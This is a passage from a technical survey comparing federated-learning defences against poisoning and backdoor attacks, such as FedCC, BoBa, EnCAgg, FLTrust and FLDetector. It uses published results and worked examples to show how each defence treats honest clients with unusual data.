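Jeong and colleagues tested the method with ten clients taking part in every round. Three were malicious in the untargeted attacks, one in the main backdoor attack and four in the split-trigger attack DBA. The non-IID tests used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2. The server used plain averaging for the first 30 rounds, then switched to the defence. The table shows test accuracy on non-IID data under the untargeted attacks.

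| Dataset and attack | Plain average | Coordinate-wise median | Multi-Krum | FLTrust | FLARE | FedCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum-directed | 57.14% | 57.12% | 45.88% | 60.80% | 49.54% | 71.13% |
| Fashion-MNIST, median-directed | 16.32% | 68.90% | 66.84% | 18.96% | 52.25% | 72.76% |
| CIFAR-10, Krum-directed | 33.69% | 35.70% | 20.50% | 41.87% | 17.03% | 52.06% |
| CIFAR-10, median-directed | 10.02% | 40.23% | 45.44% | 10.00% | 14.59% | 47.85% |
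| CIFAR-100, Krum-directed | 2.27% | 7.85% | 4.95% | 11.04% | 7.46% | 14.51% |
| CIFAR-100, median-directed | 1.00% | 10.27% | 14.52% | 1.09% | 1.00% | 16.12% |

FedCC had the highest accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-10, it beat the next-best method by about 10 points under the Krum-directed attack and by 2.4 points under the median-directed one. Against backdoors on non-IID CIFAR-10, it reached 51.56% accuracy, compared with 48.97% for the coordinate-wise median. Under DBA, its accuracy differed from FLTrust's by less than a point.

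The comparison with FLTrust is not a fair test of that method, because Jeong and colleagues ran it without its main source of evidence. FLTrust normally compares clients' updates with an update that the server trains on a root dataset. Jeong and colleagues used the previous global model in place of this dataset so that no method would have an advantage from extra data.

FLARE also did much worse in tests by Jeong and colleagues than in its own paper. With IID CIFAR-10 data and three malicious clients out of ten, Wang and colleagues reported 66.5% accuracy for FLARE under the Krum-directed attack. Jeong and colleagues reported 25.8% under the same attack. Plain averaging also did worse in the tests by Jeong and colleagues, at 49.7% instead of 62.4%, so the different networks and training schedules probably explain part of the gap. Jeong and colleagues blame FLARE's scaling of whole updates.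 Its steep trust scores may also contribute, since they can give a single client almost half the weight.

The backdoor attacker may also have been easier to find because malicious clients trained for six epochs per round and honest ones for three. The extra training could therefore partly explain a low score, as it could for an honest client with a large dataset.

The published tables don't show FedCC's accuracy without an attack or how many honest clients it excluded. Its high accuracy under attack suggests that it did not exclude too much useful data in these tests. But overall accuracy can stay high even when accuracy for one client falls sharply, and the tests leave out attack-free rounds, in which two-means clustering always excludes at least one client.

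### How much CKA contributes

Jeong and colleagues also ran FedCC with other similarity measures, and the table shows their results on non-IID CIFAR-10. Backdoor confidence measures, from 0 to 1, how likely the model is to make the attacker's intended mistake, so lower is better.

| Measure | Accuracy, median-directed | Accuracy, Krum-directed | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
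| Kernel CKA | 41.00% | 43.24% | 54.62% | 0.0118 |
| MMD | 40.90% | 32.27% | 50.51% | 0.00009 |
| Euclidean distance | 27.82% | 41.57% | 52.20% | 0.0015 |
| Cosine similarity | 33.90% | 10.04% | 53.66% | 0.0529 |
| Linear CKA | 13.13% | 39.55% | 49.53% | 0.0616 |

Kernel CKA was the most accurate under all three attacks, but by small margins. It beat MMD by 0.1 points in the first column, Euclidean distance by 1.7 in the second and cosine similarity by 1.0 in the third. MMD and Euclidean distance suppressed the backdoor better than kernel CKA did. Its advantage is that it avoided the collapses some other measures suffered under particular attacks.

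Even this conclusion is uncertain. FedCC scores 47.85% under the median-directed attack and 52.06% under the Krum-directed one in the main results, 7 and 9 points higher than the kernel CKA figures in the comparison of measures, though the settings appear to be the same. These unexplained differences exceed kernel CKA's lead over the next-best measure in any column.

### Fewer clients per round

FedCC did worse when the data was split among more clients and only some of them took part in each round. Jeong and colleagues simulated 100 clients and selected 10, 30 or 50 for each round; 30% of those selected were malicious. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

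| Share taking part | Krum-directed: median | Krum-directed: FedCC | Median-directed: median | Median-directed: FedCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.55% | 20.49% | 15.33% | 29.81% |
| 30% | 12.59% | 27.81% | 22.61% | 38.27% |
| 50% | 17.28% | 34.32% | 27.83% | 37.27% |

At 10% participation, the coordinate-wise median slightly outperformed FedCC under the Krum-directed attack. FedCC's accuracy was 20.49%, far below the 52.06% it reached with ten clients in total, although the server averaged ten models per round in both cases. With 100 clients, each has about a tenth as much data, and the server receives models from only ten of them each round. This makes the global model a less reliable reference, and a client with a rare class may not be drawn again for many rounds.

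Large federations of phones typically use only a small share of their clients each round, so this setting is more realistic. It is also harsher than necessary, because every draw contained exactly 30% malicious clients.

### Imitating honest representations

An attacker who knows that the server compares representations can try to copy those of honest clients. Wang and colleagues tested this against FLARE in 2022. They took the backdoor attack that is already designed to stay close to honest updates and added a penalty for the distance, within each class, between the malicious model's average penultimate-layer output and the honest average.

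FLARE still reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The attacker received an above-average trust score in two of the roughly 20 rounds, but the backdoor failed in those rounds too. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to plant the backdoor while avoiding detection.

This is encouraging, but the attack imitated only the average for each class, while MMD compares whole distributions. An attacker could instead minimise an estimate of the MMD itself. Wang and colleagues also defined detection loosely, counting the attacker as detected when its trust score was below average. By that standard, four of the seven honest clients in the earlier example with counts from 2 to 8 would also be detected, because their weights fall below the average of 10%.

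A simpler attack may avoid the problem altogether by leaving the penultimate layer alone. Suppose three of ten clients train honestly on cats and dogs and then exchange the cat and dog rows of their output layer. Their penultimate weights and outputs are exactly those of honest clients, so neither FLARE nor FedCC has any reason to distrust them. If all ten clients have equal weight and the honest clients' rows are about the same as before, the new cat row is

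$$0.7\,w_{\text{cat}} + 0.3\,w_{\text{dog}}$$

and the dog row is the reverse. The model still prefers the right class, but by only 40% of the previous margin. If the attackers send twice the change, the new cat row becomes $0.4\,w_{\text{cat}} + 0.6\,w_{\text{dog}}$ and the model labels cats as dogs. A server could catch this attack by checking the output layer as well, but that is the layer in which label skew makes honest clients differ most.

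Jeong and colleagues say that attackers who deliberately imitate honest representations remain an open problem for FedCC, and they offer no formal guarantee against them. They also note that they tested only small networks and small image datasets, that all clients must use the same network design, and that kernel CKA adds computation that could become a burden in large federations. The time needed for FLARE's pairwise comparisons grows even faster with the number of clients. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the comparisons took 3.2 seconds for ten clients and 28.3 seconds for fifty.

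## Deciding which cluster of clients is honest

Clustering sorts clients into groups but does not show which groups are honest. A server that uses it has to decide how many groups to form and which to trust. FedCC, for instance, always forms two groups and trusts the larger. Both decisions depend on assumptions about honest clients, and when an assumption is wrong, the clients harmed are usually those with unusual data.

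### How many groups to form

In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise defences that, like FedCC, form two groups even when all clients are honest. They also criticise density clustering, which treats each crowded region of updates as a group and everything else as noise. Honest updates may be so scattered that they count as noise, while coordinated attackers' updates form a crowded region that looks trustworthy.

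The server can also try several numbers of groups and keep the one with the best silhouette score. For each update, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is close to 1 when the update lies well inside its own group. The server averages this over all the updates. The score needs at least two groups, so this method cannot conclude that all the clients belong together either.

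In one set of invented scores from the FedCC examples, four common clients score 0.92, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, three rare-class clients score 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84, and three attackers score 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64. Putting the attackers in one group and everyone else in another gives an average silhouette of 0.76. Giving each type of client its own group raises this to 0.81, so the server correctly chooses three groups. But if it then trusts only the largest group, it keeps the four common clients and removes the rare-class clients along with the attackers. With two groups, it would have kept the rare-class clients. More accurate clustering can therefore harm honest clients if the server still trusts only one group.

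### Which group to trust

Trusting the largest group works only if at least one group of honest clients is larger than every group of attackers. An honest majority doesn't guarantee this. If 60 honest clients form four groups of 15, and 20 attackers send updates similar to each other, the attackers form the largest group even though they are only a quarter of all clients.

Other rules classify groups by how similar their members are. Some label the group with the most similar members honest, while others label it malicious. The first approach assumes that honest clients produce similar updates because they are all learning the same task, while attackers corrupt their updates in different ways. It works against attackers who add random noise.

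The opposite rule treats close similarity as a sign of collusion. FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, assumes that malicious clients with a shared goal send similar updates, while honest clients with different data do not. It gives a client less weight the higher the cosine similarity between its past updates and those of other clients. In simplified form, the weight is 1 minus the client's highest similarity to any other client. CosDefense also treats high similarity as suspicious, but it compares the last layer of each client's update with that of the global model.

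The cats, dogs and birds example shows how each rule can fail. In one case, three honest clients each have data on a single animal, and three attackers send copies of one harmful update. In the other, three honest clients have identical balanced data, and three attackers each take the same honest update and add their own random noise, three times as long as the update.

| Clients | Similarity among honest clients | Similarity among attackers | Rule that removes the less similar group | Rule that removes the more similar group |
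|---|---|---|---|---|
| One animal per honest client, copied attack | 0 | 1 | Removes the honest clients | Removes the attackers |
| Balanced honest clients, noisy attack | 1 | About 0.1 | Removes the attackers | Removes the honest clients |

The honest clients in the first case are like specialist clinics that each treat a different disease, while those in the second are like branches of one clinic with similar patients. If two branches have a similarity of 0.95, the simplified FoolsGold rule gives each a weight of 0.05. A specialist clinic whose highest similarity is 0.3 gets a weight of 0.7.

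Malicious clients that relabel the same class may send similar updates, whereas those that add independent Gaussian noise send updates that are less alike. A server may face both kinds of attacker, and *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) considers both. Clients encrypt their models so that the server can't see them but can still project each layer onto the same layer of the global model. The server then clusters these projections to filter out malicious clients.

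Attackers can also make their updates differ from one another. Wang, Shi and colleagues raise this objection to CONTRA, a defence that assumes any two malicious updates are closer in direction than any two honest ones. In 2024, they tested CONTRA and their own method, BoBa, against four backdoor attacks. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images containing the backdoor trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

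| Attack | Plain average | CONTRA | BoBa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (trains on triggered images) | 96.0% | 37.9% | 0.3% |
| Alternate (also stays close to honest updates) | 69.2% | 24.9% | 0.2% |
| DBA (splits the trigger among clients) | 17.8% | 35.4% | 0.9% |
| Sybil (attackers send identical models) | 62.7% | 56.0% | 0.4% |

CONTRA doubled the success rate of DBA, an attack in which malicious clients train on different parts of the trigger. It also did little against attackers who submitted identical models, which should be the easiest case for it. One reason may be that only five of the 50 clients were malicious and the server drew ten clients per round. About three rounds in four therefore included at most one attacker, so there were no copies to compare within the round. Comparing clients' past updates, as FoolsGold does, can partly make up for this.

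### Malicious majorities in small groups

One way to protect honest clients with unusual data is to group clients with similar data and compare each client only with others in its group. Each group is smaller than the full set of clients, so attackers need fewer clients to outnumber the honest ones in a group.

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the 80 honest clients fall into ten groups of eight according to the most common class in their data. Nine attackers can become the majority in a group by imitating its data.

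| Group | Honest clients | Malicious clients | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| A group without attackers | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| A group that nine attackers imitate | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| A group that all 20 attackers imitate | 8 | 20 | 71% |

Inside the group with nine attackers, any rule that follows the majority removes the honest clients, even though four-fifths of all clients are honest.

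This can happen without planning. If the server divided the same 100 clients at random into 20 groups of five, on average about one group would have at least three attackers. Groups of 20 would almost never have a malicious majority, but they would mix clients with less similar data.

### GeminiGuard's two checks

GeminiGuard avoids choosing one honest cluster. Lyu and colleagues let the server keep updates from every cluster and remove only those far from all the cluster centres:

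1. The server describes each client by its model's weights, the sum of its cosine similarities to the other clients' models and the sum of its distances from them.
2. It clusters these descriptions with k-means, which assigns each client to the nearest of $k$ centres, and uses the silhouette score to choose $k$.
3. It removes any client farther than a fixed threshold from the nearest centre.
4. It runs 50 auxiliary images through each remaining model and records the activations of every layer except the output layer.
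5. It calculates the maximum mean discrepancy between each pair of models, and each client's average distance $d_i$ from the others.
6. It averages the updates, weighting each client in proportion to $\exp(1/(d_i\tau))$, where $\tau$ is a temperature.

A group of honest clients with rare classes can pass the distance check if it has its own cluster, but so can a group of coordinated attackers. The defense then has to catch the attacking group by its low weight.

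But the weights again favour the largest group. Suppose seven common clients and three rare-class clients pass the distance check, and the distance between two models is 0.1 within a group and 0.5 between groups. The average distance is then 0.23 for a common client and 0.41 for a rare-class client. With a temperature of 1, the three rare-class clients together get about 6% of the weight, compared with 30% under equal weights. If all the distances were ten times smaller, they would get almost no weight. Three attackers at the same distances would get the same weights as the rare-class clients.

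Lyu and colleagues tested five backdoor attacks on three datasets and five kinds of uneven data, with 20% of clients malicious. The attacks succeeded on at most 1.11% of triggered inputs across all tests, and on at most 0.59% on CIFAR-10 with two labels per client. Under three untargeted attacks on the same split, accuracy was between 62.5% and 62.9%, compared with 63.2% for plain averaging without an attack.

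Checking three layers instead of only the penultimate one lowered the IBA backdoor's success rate from 2.17% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 with two labels per client. Lyu and colleagues also trained an attacker to imitate the average honest update and its hidden layers, and report that GeminiGuard sharply reduced this attack's success.

These results are strong evidence that GeminiGuard stops the attacks tested. They are weaker evidence of how it treats honest clients, because the published results do not include the number of honest clients removed or the weights of those that remained.

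### Grouping clients by their data in BoBa

BoBa estimates which classes each client's data contains before evaluating the client's update. For each class, the server adds up the changes in that class's row of output weights. If the inputs to the output layer are never negative, only the client's own examples of a class can increase that class's sum.

In the three-animal example, the cats-only client's sums are 0.67 for cats and −0.33 each for dogs and birds, so the server correctly concludes that this client has mostly cats. The balanced client's sums are all zero. In the tests, the server judged whether each client had plenty of examples of each class. It was always right, except with the mildest uneven split, where it was right 89% to 96% of the time.

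This method infers the labels a client used, which may be false. The label-flipping client, which labels its cats as dogs, has sums of −0.33 for cats, 0.33 for dogs and 0 for birds, so the server would compare it with clients that have many dogs. Its update has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to an honest dogs-only client's update. The balanced client's update has exactly the same similarity, so the label-flipping client would not stand out. BoBa targets backdoors, which usually add mislabelled images to otherwise normal data, but a backdoor attacker can also influence which clients it is compared with.

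After inferring the classes, the server takes these steps:

1. It forms one cluster per class from clients with plenty of examples of that class. A client can belong to several clusters.
2. It removes clients from the larger clusters until the clusters are about the same size and each client belongs to about the same number of them.
3. Within each cluster, every client casts votes for its nearest neighbours, about half the cluster, and the server counts these votes on the clients' behalf.
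4. It adds up each client's votes over all its clusters and turns the totals into trust scores in the same way as FLARE, so a client with three votes fewer than another gets only 5% as much trust.
5. It scales all updates to the same length and averages them, weighted by current and past trust.

As in FLARE, counting votes limits what attackers gain by sending identical updates. A client that belongs to several clusters also does not depend on the judgement of one small group.

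Another rule excludes any client whose trust score in the previous round was below that round's median. Unless scores are tied, half the clients in every round fall below the median. With ten clients per round and one attacker among them on average, at least four of those five are typically honest. The exclusion affects them only if the server draws them again in the next round, but a client with unusual data may score low each time it takes part.

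Across three image datasets and four attacks, BoBa kept the attack success rate at or below 0.9%. Without an attack, BoBa reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.1% for plain averaging. The clients' data differed fairly mildly, since 60% of the data was divided equally among all clients and only the remaining 40% was divided by class. The main results do not show how often honest clients lost influence.

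The tests also rarely gave attackers a majority in a cluster. Each round had ten clients, and each client was in about five of the ten clusters, so a cluster had about five members and a majority required three attackers. Only about one round in twenty included at least three. Wang, Shi and colleagues report that the defence worked well while fewer than 30% of clients were malicious. They also tested attackers that pretended to have plenty of examples of every class, which did not raise their trust scores. But pretending to have every class spreads the attackers across clusters. Attackers who all pretended to have the same rare class would be a harder test.

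Multi-centre clustering, which RFCL uses, also allows several honest groups by keeping a separate centre for each. In a related method by Ghosh and colleagues, the server groups clients by the models that best fit their data, then applies a trimmed mean within each group. This prevents clients with common data from outweighing a rare group, but does not protect the group from attackers who join it. In a group of five, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end can withstand one attacker but not three.

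### Known honest clients in EnCAgg

A server that already knows some honest clients does not have to assume that the largest cluster is honest. EnCAgg assumes that the server knows at least two and at most half of the honest clients. The known clients might be hospitals run by the organisation that operates the server.

The server first finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and reduces each update to its position along them. It then measures the distances between the positions of the known honest clients' updates and uses one of the smaller distances as the radius for density clustering. Five known honest clients give ten distances, and EnCAgg uses the second smallest by default. Updates with enough neighbours within this radius form clusters, and the rest are noise.

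The server trusts the cluster that contains the two clients whose distance set the radius. If those two clients are noise points, it picks the cluster whose centre is nearest to them. It keeps only members within three radii of a known honest client, to stop attackers from forming a chain that leads away from the honest cluster. It discards the other clusters but reconsiders the noise points.

In this second step, a small neural network generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest cluster. Suppose the radius is 1 and an honest update lies 1.6 beyond the edge, too far to join. Several artificial updates 0.8 beyond the edge can link it to the cluster when the server repeats the clustering. The server then discards the artificial updates and averages the real ones. A malicious update in the same position would also join, so this step works only if malicious updates lie farther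 from the cluster than honest outliers do.

EnCAgg helps scattered honest clients more than honest minorities that cluster together. If enough rare-class clients have similar updates, they form their own cluster, and the server discards it before the recovery step. It does so even if one of those clients is known to be honest, unless that client is one of the two that set the radius. EnCAgg therefore allows for one honest cluster and some outliers, but not several honest clusters.

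Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to 10% or 60% of them malicious. The table shows accuracy under ALIE and Min-Max, the two attacks that use the spread of honest updates to disguise malicious ones. DPFLA splits clients into two groups and treats the larger as honest, and FLGuardian clusters the updates layer by layer.

| Method | No attack | ALIE, 10% | Min-Max, 10% | ALIE, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
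|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.03% | 37.07% | 43.29% | 16.84% | 15.60% |
| DPFLA | 81.52% | 39.53% | 41.38% | 17.07% | 16.87% |
| FLGuardian | 81.40% | 80.38% | 80.12% | 16.56% | 16.58% |
| EnCAgg | 81.57% | 81.01% | 80.58% | 80.69% | 80.39% |

With 10% malicious clients, EnCAgg was only about half a point better than FLGuardian. Its large advantage came at 60%, where methods that rely on an honest majority fail. The malicious clients could choose in each round whether to attack, so the share of malicious updates was at most 60% and may often have been lower.

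The tests also don't compare EnCAgg with the obvious alternative, in which a server that knows several honest clients averages only their updates. This would withstand any number of attackers among the remaining clients, but it would lose the other honest clients' data. The comparison would show how much the clustering adds.

The recovery step made little difference to overall performance. In a test on news recommendation with 10% malicious clients, removing it lowered the scores by about 0.1 points, while clustering without first reducing the updates to two directions lowered them by about 0.7. These scores are averages, so the few recovered clients could still have benefited more. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many honest clients were removed or how they divided the CIFAR-10 images, so it is unclear how much unusual data these clients had.

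An attacker who knows the method can hide changes in the directions the server ignores. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack and found an accuracy of 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. The other methods scored 76% or less at 60%. A large change shared by many attackers would become one of the two main directions, so the server could see it.

### FedCLEAN and gaps between scores

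*FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025) separates clients at a gap in their scores instead of fixing the number of groups. The server trains a copy of the model on 250 images and records its activations. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on how these activations vary. Clients whose activations the autoencoder reconstructs badly get high errors. The server accepts clients in order, starting with the lowest error, until it reaches a gap larger than 30% of the range between the lowest and highest errors. Ben Ghali and colleagues call this trust propagation.

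The acceptable gap depends on the worst client present. In the invented example below, six common clients have errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.9, and an honest rare-class client has an error of 2.9.

| Other clients and their errors | Largest acceptable gap | Clients removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | The rare-class client |
| Two attackers: 6 and 7 | 1.8 | Both attackers |
| The same two attackers and a decoy: 25 | 7.2 | Only the decoy |

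As with FedCC, the presence of obvious attackers makes the rare-class client less likely to be rejected. It can also help subtler attackers avoid rejection, because one malicious client can send a very bad update to widen the acceptable gap for the other malicious clients.

FedCLEAN was tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, and either two classes per client or a Dirichlet parameter of 1. Under four untargeted attacks, it caught every attacker and removed no honest clients. Without an attack, it removed between 0.04% and 0.68% of honest clients, while FedCAM, an earlier method that rejects any client with an above-average error, removed about 48%. These are the clearest false-positive figures for any method in this section, but the attacks were simple, such as reversing the signs of the weights or adding noise, and none planted a backdoor.

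In the same tests, accuracy was a poor indicator of how many honest clients a defence removed. On Fashion-MNIST with Dirichlet skew and no attack, FedCAM removed 48.7% of honest clients and reached 74.37% accuracy, almost the same as the 74.39% without a defence. FedCLEAN removed only 0.12% of honest clients but reached 70.86% accuracy. Ben Ghali and colleagues attribute such differences to the random assignment of images at the start of each experiment. High accuracy for GeminiGuard, BoBa or EnCAgg is therefore weak evidence that these methods kept most honest clients.

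### GShield and a trusted opening phase

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, assume that there are no attackers in the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server compares the last-layer gradients by cosine similarity, forms two groups and trusts the largest and densest. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities in that group. In later rounds, it accepts a client with similarity $s_i$ if

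$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

where $z$ is a fixed limit. If $\mu$ is 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 2, the server accepts similarities from 0.4 to 0.8. It therefore rejects clients that are unusually similar to the others as well as those that are unusually different.

The trusted phase doesn't ensure that the profile covers all honest clients. The server always forms two groups, so it excludes some clients in every round of this phase, even though the method assumes that all clients are honest during it. A rare-class client excluded at this stage does not contribute to the profile and may fail the test for the rest of training. An attacker could also behave honestly until the trusted phase ends, although its later updates would still have to match the profile.

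Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Between 5% and 25% of the clients were malicious and relabelled examples of one class. With 25% malicious clients and five trusted rounds, the model still recognised 76.8% of that class on CIC-Darknet2020, a set of network traffic records, compared with less than 1% under each of the other four defences. The gain was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the rate was 92.3% with GShield and 88.8% with the trimmed mean. More trusted rounds did not always help, and with 15 the rate on CIC-Darknet2020 fell to 62.3%. Sameera and colleagues describe the clients they remove as malicious or "low-quality", but the main results do not show how many were honest clients with unusual data.

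## Evidence beyond comparison with other clients

GShield learns from a trusted opening phase and EnCAgg from a few known honest clients, but both still evaluate a client by its resemblance to others. A server can also use its own clean data, a client's past updates, signs that an update came from real training, or a mistake that someone finds after the model is in use. Clean data and a discovered mistake come from outside the updates, so they can sometimes distinguish an attack from honest but unusual data even when both would produce the same updates. Past updates and signs of training cannot do this, and help only if attackers behave differently from honest clients in some particular way.

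### FLTrust and the root dataset

In FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020, the server trains on a root dataset in every round, as a client would, and uses the result as a reference. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, describe the rule in words. With $\Delta_0$ for the server's update and $\Delta_i$ for client $i$'s, the trust score and the combined update are

$$S_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k S_k}\sum_k S_k\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

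FLTrust scores each client by comparing its update with the server's, and gives the client no weight if its update points away from the server's. It also rescales every client's update to the length of the server's, so an attacker gains nothing by multiplying its update by 100. No client's score depends on the other clients, so FLTrust does not need an honest majority.

It does need the right root dataset. The table shows the trust scores in the cats, dogs and birds example for two root datasets, one with equal numbers of all three animals and one with only cats and dogs.

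| Client | Balanced root dataset | Root dataset without birds |
|---|---|---|
| Cats-only (honest) | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Birds-only (honest) | 0.58 | 0 |
| Label-flipping (malicious) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Without birds in the root dataset, the server ignores the honest birds-only client and keeps the attacker.

Even a root dataset that fairly samples everyone's data can have this effect. Suppose the animals share features, so that the dot product of any two animals' representations is 0.5. Training on cats or dogs then works partly against training on birds. In the untrained model, the birds-only client's similarity to the server's update is positive only if birds make up more than a fifth of the root dataset. So if one photograph in ten shows a bird, in both the clients' data and the root dataset, FLTrust gives the birds-only client no weight.

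*FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measured how many honest clients FLTrust removes. The experiments used 100 clients, 28 of them malicious, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and a root dataset of 500 examples. On average, FLTrust removed 10.5% to 23.0% of honest clients per round, depending on the dataset and the attack. It removed every attacker in two of the untargeted attacks, but missed at least 95% of attackers using ALIE and at least 83% of those planting backdoors.

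FLTrust does worse with a small root dataset. On MNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, Gangwal and colleagues found that it needed more than 2,000 root examples, over three times the number a client held, to match their own method. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) gave the server only 50. When the model had to label tweets as positive or negative, FLTrust's accuracy without an attack was 49.4%, no better than guessing, while plain averaging reached 66.0%.

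### SafeFL's synthetic data

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, avoid the need for real root data. Their method, SafeFL, creates a test set from the history of the global model:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models, averages the largest cluster and stores the resulting global model.
2. It creates 100 synthetic examples and adjusts them until training on them imitates the global model's progress. It starts from a stored model $w_a$, trains on the synthetic examples for 15 steps to get $\hat w$, and reduces $\lVert \hat w - w_{a+15}\rVert^2$, the squared distance to the model stored 15 rounds later. It repeats this from many starting points.
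3. In every later round, it measures each client's loss, the error of the client's model on the synthetic examples.
4. It flags clients with high losses.

SafeFL has two versions of the last step. The median version keeps clients whose loss is at or below the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. It therefore flags about half the clients, however many are malicious. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it flags at least 20 of the 70 honest clients even if it catches every attacker. With no attackers, it flags 50 clients. The clustering version groups clients by loss and keeps the largest group, so it can keep everyone when the losses are similar.

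Dou and colleagues tested both versions on data split by probability, with half of each class's examples going to that class's own group of clients. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they kept the natural differences between clients. The table shows the percentage of honest clients that each method flagged when there was no attack, calculated from the published detection accuracy. It includes FLDetector and FedREDefense, which are discussed below.

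| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 18% | 23% | 11% | 17% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 48% | 37% | 32% |
| FedREDefense | 22% | 7% | 9% | 26% |
| SafeFL, median | 6% | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| SafeFL, clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The clustering version did best, but these results have two problems. First, the median version's figures should be close to 50%, unless nearly all the clients had exactly the same loss. Second, in the tests with attackers, the published accuracy matches the published error rates only if the columns for false positives and missed attackers are swapped. The tests without attackers avoid the second problem, because every error in them is a false positive.

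The tests may also have favored honest clients. In Dou and colleagues' procedure, each client takes a single training step per round, so its model has little chance to drift. If clients instead made several passes through their own data, the model of a client with only a few classes might have a high loss on synthetic examples of the other classes.

SafeFL also relies on the majority twice. Its synthetic examples imitate a model trained on the largest cluster, and the clustering version then accepts the models whose losses form the largest group. If rare-class clients fall outside the largest cluster in the opening rounds, the synthetic examples may contain no trace of their classes, so recognising those classes would not lower their models' losses.

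### FLDetector and predicted updates

An honest client with unusual data is likely to be unusual in the same way in every round. FLDetector, a method from 2022, therefore compares each client's update with a prediction based on that client's previous update. The prediction rests on a standard approximation. If the global model moves from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, a client's gradient $g$ changes by about

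$$g(w_t) - g(w_{t-1}) \approx H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves. The server estimates $H$ from the global models. It records how far each client departs from its predictions over ten rounds, then divides the clients into two groups and flags the less consistent one.

In the earlier example, eight clients send $w$ and two send $w - 2.5$. If the model moves from 0.6 to 0.5, all ten gradients fall by 0.1, which matches the prediction with $H = 1$. FLDetector therefore cannot determine whether the two clients are malicious, however many rounds it runs.

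The shared Hessian can also make an honest client look less consistent than an attacker. Suppose a client's data give it the gradient $3w$. When the model moves from 0.6 to 0.5, this client's gradient falls by 0.3, but the shared Hessian predicts a fall of 0.1, so the prediction is off by 0.2. For an attacker that sends the same number in every round, the prediction is off by only 0.1.

Tests with non-IID data gave similar results. The first three rows below come from Xie and colleagues, who used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The last three come from Jia and colleagues, who used the probability-based split with a share of 0.5 and made 20 of 100 clients malicious.

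| Dataset and attack | Honest clients flagged | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median-directed | 8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Max | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor, updates tripled | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor, updates at normal length | 54% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case backdoor | 80% | 100% |
| MNIST, backdoor, updates at normal length | 4% | 5% |

FLDetector flagged all the honest clients and none of the attackers under the Min-Max attack. Xie and colleagues explain that some attacks produce steadier updates than honest training does, especially when the data are very uneven. FLDetector also needs every client to take part in every round, so it can't be used in most federations of phones.

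### KeTS and falling trust scores

Gangwal and colleagues designed KeTS to keep honest outliers. It compares each client's latest update with that client's previous one, without a prediction. Every client starts with a trust score $T$ of 1. After each round in which the client takes part, the server computes

$$d = \bigl(1 - \cos(\Delta^{t}, \Delta^{t-1})\bigr) + \lVert \Delta^{t} - \Delta^{t-1}\rVert, \qquad T^{t} = \max(0,\ T^{t-1} - 0.1\,d)$$

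A client whose cosine similarity is negative gets a trust score of zero and is permanently excluded. To choose among the other clients, the server fits a smooth curve to the distribution of the clients' trust scores, finds the last local minimum before 1, and includes only clients with scores above it in the average.

Because $d$ is never negative, trust can only fall, and it falls faster for clients that send longer updates. Suppose two honest clients each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 between consecutive updates. If one sends updates of length 0.5, its trust lasts about 31 rounds. If the other sends updates of length 2, perhaps because it has more data and takes more steps, its trust lasts about ten rounds.

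A change of direction is worse. In the one-parameter example, suppose an honest client's data fit best at $w = 0.4$ and the global model moves from 0.3 to 0.5. The client's update reverses direction, and KeTS permanently removes the client. A client whose data fit best at $w = 2.5$ keeps sending updates in the same direction, so KeTS keeps it. KeTS can therefore treat a client with unusual data better than one whose data resemble the average, but an attacker whose updates always point in one direction benefits too.

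The 2025 tests of KeTS used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Without an attack, KeTS reached 83.67% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 83.77% for plain averaging. Under each of six untargeted attacks, KeTS stayed above 82% on MNIST and above 60% on Fashion-MNIST. Plain averaging reached 61.30% on Fashion-MNIST without an attack. Honest clients' updates barely changed direction from one round to the next.

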